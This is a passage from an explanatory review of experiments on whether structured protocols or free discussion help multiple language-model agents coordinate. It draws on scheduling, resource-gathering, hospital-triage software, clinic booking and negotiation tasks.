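*MASBench* provides stronger evidence that a protocol can help agents reach an agreement. In its scheduling task, five agents with private calendars have five rounds to find a 20-minute slot when everyone is free. The benchmark contains 200 sets of calendars, each with two to five suitable slots. A run succeeds only if the agents agree on one of these slots.

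In the basic version, the agents negotiate in ordinary language. A second version adds a memory that tracks free time and the slots agents have suggested or rejected. The full version also divides the negotiation into three phases, in which agents first compare their availability broadly, then propose specific slots, and finally vote on a numbered list.

| Model | Conversation | Conversation with memory | Phased protocol with memory |
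|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 1% | 2% | 42% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 17% | 36.5% | 62.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 22.5% | 38% | 63% |
| Qwen-Plus | 13.5% | 40% | 63.5% |

The fair comparison is between the last two columns, because comparing the full version with basic conversation would attribute gains from better memory to the protocol. The protocol raised success by 23.5 to 40 percentage points. With 200 cases, each gain is more than four standard errors.

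One set of calendars shows how the protocol helped. In conversation with memory, four agents voted for 8:00 on day 4. The fifth replied only "Day 4 08:00-08:20", which the agent leading the talks didn't count as a vote. Everyone was free at that time, but the talks ended without a meeting being scheduled. With the protocol, the same slot was one of 15 on a numbered list, and it received all five votes in round three.

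This resembles the agreements that Albayaydh and Zhao's software missed, but here the mistake happened within the negotiation. An explicit vote prevented a real failure rather than just making a success easier to count. But missed votes are probably not the main problem. The researchers examined 40 poor runs from all versions and attributed 17 mainly to the agents' failure to find a suitable slot and 15 to mistakes about whether a proposed slot was suitable. The broad search and the long list of options may have mattered as much as the vote.

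Compared with conversation with memory, the protocol roughly halved the length of Gemini's messages and shortened Qwen's slightly, but it lengthened those of GPT-5-nano and DeepSeek by more than half. These figures exclude private reasoning.

### When structure makes less difference

Another MASBench task comes closer to the first three versions of a fair test. Four to eight agents explore a grid, collect resources and deliver them to warehouses. Each agent sees only its surroundings. The table compares agents that had the same kind of memory but could send no messages, free-form messages, or messages with fields for their state, observations and plans. Agents that could send messages first decided whether to send one and to whom. Scores are percentages of a reference score for each map.

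| Model | No messages | Free-form messages | Structured messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 50.7 | 59.0 | 60.7 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 25.8 | 28.6 | 30.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 50.1 | 59.0 | 60.1 |
| Qwen-Plus | 53.4 | 59.8 | 62.1 |

Free-form messages added between 3 and 9 points, and structure added only 1 to 2 more. The paper gives no error bars for these averages, so the smaller gains are uncertain. Structure probably helped less here than in scheduling because the agents on the grid didn't all have to agree on one outcome. An unclear message might send one agent the wrong way for a few moves, but an unclear vote in scheduling can keep the meeting from being scheduled.

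Structured messages were also 20–46% shorter. But when the researchers counted everything the models generated while deciding what to send, the saving shrank to less than 3% for Gemini and DeepSeek.

In a third task, two agents each held half the evidence needed to answer a question. Typed messages raised scores by 1 to 7 points and cut message length by 45–73%. However, the typed version also required the first message to ask a question and not give a final answer. In one example from free dialogue, an agent answered wrongly before its partner had said anything. Telling agents in free dialogue to ask first might also have prevented this.

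The agents in MASBench all have the same goal, so none has a reason to exaggerate or to hide the worst deal it would accept. The benchmark therefore shows that structure can help agents coordinate, but not that it helps them bargain.

### Group chat and written specifications

Conversation can also fail to coordinate agents on the same team. In *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), teams of Claude agents wrote software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep costs low, but it was impossible to do both. A manager divided the work among eight coders, who couldn't message each other directly. With three of the five models tested, the teams' software caught far fewer cases than software written by a single agent.

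The researchers tried several remedies. These are the average improvements across the five models in the share of sepsis cases caught, compared with the ordinary team:

| Change | Improvement, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 |
| Safety specification written by the manager | 15.2 |
| One coder responsible for the safety of the whole system | 26.4 |
| Specification and responsible coder | 31.8 |
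| A single agent instead of a team | 24.1 |

The specification produced a statistically significant improvement and group chat did not, but the two estimates differ by less than 3 points, so these figures don't show that a specification works better than a chat. Both helped some models more than others. Only the combination of a specification and a responsible coder worked reliably, though it fell somewhat short for one model in a second task, building a news recommender.

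The specification and the chat seem to work differently. Teams with a chat did better mostly when their agents tested the finished program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. The specification hardly changed how often agents did those things, and Srinivasan and colleagues infer that it made each coder's decisions more cautious. This suggests that negotiators' written agreements should also name who must check that the combined plan works.

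The study provides only limited evidence about joint value. Catching more cases also meant spending more on treatment, and the researchers used a single agent's choice as the standard for the right balance between the two.

### One agent for everyone

A single agent can also serve users who want different things. Paliskara and colleagues used 77 scenarios in four settings to compare three arrangements: one coordinator that received every user's request, one agent per user with messaging between agents, and one agent per user without messaging.

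In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared a budget for running AI jobs that was too small for all of them. With Claude Opus 5, silent agents achieved 7% of the best possible value, agents that could message each other achieved 30%, and a single coordinator agent that set the priorities achieved 64%. In larger groups, many agents never acted.

Direct messages could also hurt performance. In a fully booked clinic, agents had to find appointments for urgent patients and rebook the people they displaced. On the cases that both kinds of team attempted, Opus 5 agents succeeded 81.0% of the time without direct messages and 69.5% with them. The agents without direct messages could all still read shared patient notes and the calendar.

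The clearest evidence for enforcing a rule comes from agents arranging group meals, bookings and trips. One user had a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish. Agents almost always sent the request to the agent placing the order, but that agent had it in its context only 47–67% of the time, because it often ordered before the message arrived.

Paliskara and colleagues took cases in which teams had ignored the request and ran them again with different remedies:

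| Remedy | Request kept, Opus 5 | Request kept, Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 30.3% |
| Only a designated leader can place the order | 47.4% | 29.4% |
| No order until the agent has read its messages | 73.1% | 62.3% |

The row with no remedy is a necessary control because an agent that failed once will sometimes succeed on a second attempt. Without it, the designated leader would appear to have fixed nearly half of Opus 5's failures. Blocking the order until the agent had read its messages made a large difference, even though the agents could still write anything. A designer can therefore enforce one important step without replacing free discussion.

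Better instructions can help as much as new rules. In the clinic scenario, the Opus 5 team's success rate rose from 70.5% to 95.3% when agents were told to insist on a same-day appointment, use information from other callers and book before ending a call. The coordinator succeeded 84.3% of the time, but it wasn't given those instructions, so the comparison doesn't show that a team is better.

A coordinator is a useful benchmark for how much is lost by dividing the work, but it often isn't a realistic alternative. For example, a buyer and a supplier would have to reveal their thresholds to the same agent and trust it to treat both fairly.

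### The case for free discussion

The best argument for free discussion is that a schema contains only what its designer thought of. Suppose the buyer and supplier in the shipment example can only exchange offers with fields for price, quantity and date. The supplier has a half-empty truck passing the buyer's warehouse on Wednesday night, and could deliver early and charge less if someone were there to unload. Its agent could ask in free discussion whether someone can unload, but the schema only lets it offer Wednesday at a lower price, without stating the condition.

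Giving reasons also helps. If the buyer simply rejects Wednesday, the supplier learns only that the date is unacceptable, but if the buyer explains that its warehouse is full until Thursday, the supplier might offer to store the goods overnight. Bădică and colleagues similarly argue that language models can resolve complex issues that are hard to express mathematically, though the results are harder to predict and analyze.

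The experiments above were unlikely to show this advantage because every possible outcome was known in advance. Albayaydh and Zhao's agents could only divide two known goods, and the agents in the scheduling task could only choose a time, so free discussion could not uncover new options. These tasks favor structured protocols, while a task with many unforeseen options would favor free discussion.

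In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026), which tested agents built on two models, removing communication harmed coordination more than removing memory or reasoning. The agents used messages to settle what to do together, who should act and when. A structured protocol could carry much of that information, so the result doesn't show that messages need to be free-form. The supply-chain experiment in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* is more relevant because it added free text to structured offers, which slightly improved efficiency, mainly for weaker models.

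Other evidence suggests that agents often fail to use the freedom they have. Psychologists study a similar problem with *hidden-profile tasks*, in which each member of a group has a different clue and only the combined clues reveal the right answer. A review of studies with people, summarized in *Consilience* (2026), found that groups spent much more time on facts everyone knew than on facts only one member had. According to the same paper, groups of language models have many of the same problems, and more rounds of discussion don't necessarily help.

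A group can benefit from its members' private clues even without free argument. In *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026), agents could send only a recommendation and at most one clue per round. The researchers' model predicts that such a discussion can correct a mistaken majority only if agents don't withhold disagreement too often. A protocol could require each agent to state one relevant fact or objection before a vote, but agents with opposing interests would still have reasons to hide some facts.

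The agents in the catering experiment were free to invent terms but left out obvious contingency clauses. Sajja and Zimmermann also found that both sides often passed over a better proposal before reaching their final agreement. Adding structure to the agents' planning doesn't reliably solve these problems. In Cosentino and colleagues' car-sale experiment, requiring trade plans didn't make deals more efficient, but telling each agent the other's priorities cut the average distance from an efficient deal from 0.084 to 0.053.

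A negotiation can use more than one format. *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (2026) distinguishes protocols with a single fixed schema, protocols with several to choose from, and protocols whose schemas agents can renegotiate during the exchange. With the last kind, the supplier's agent could propose a new field for unloading times. If the buyer's agent agreed, both could use the field in formal offers that software can check.

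A direct test would include a source of value that the original schema can't express. In the two-good task, for example, only agent 1 might know that sending all the goods in one delivery would save 40 points, which the agents could share. Researchers could then compare free discussion, a fixed schema, a fixed schema with free text alongside it, and a schema that agents can extend. They should count how often agents find the saving and how often it appears in the final deal, because an agent could mention it and still leave it out of the offer. Half the trials should contain no hidden saving, to measure the drawbacks of the extra discussion when it can't reveal one.
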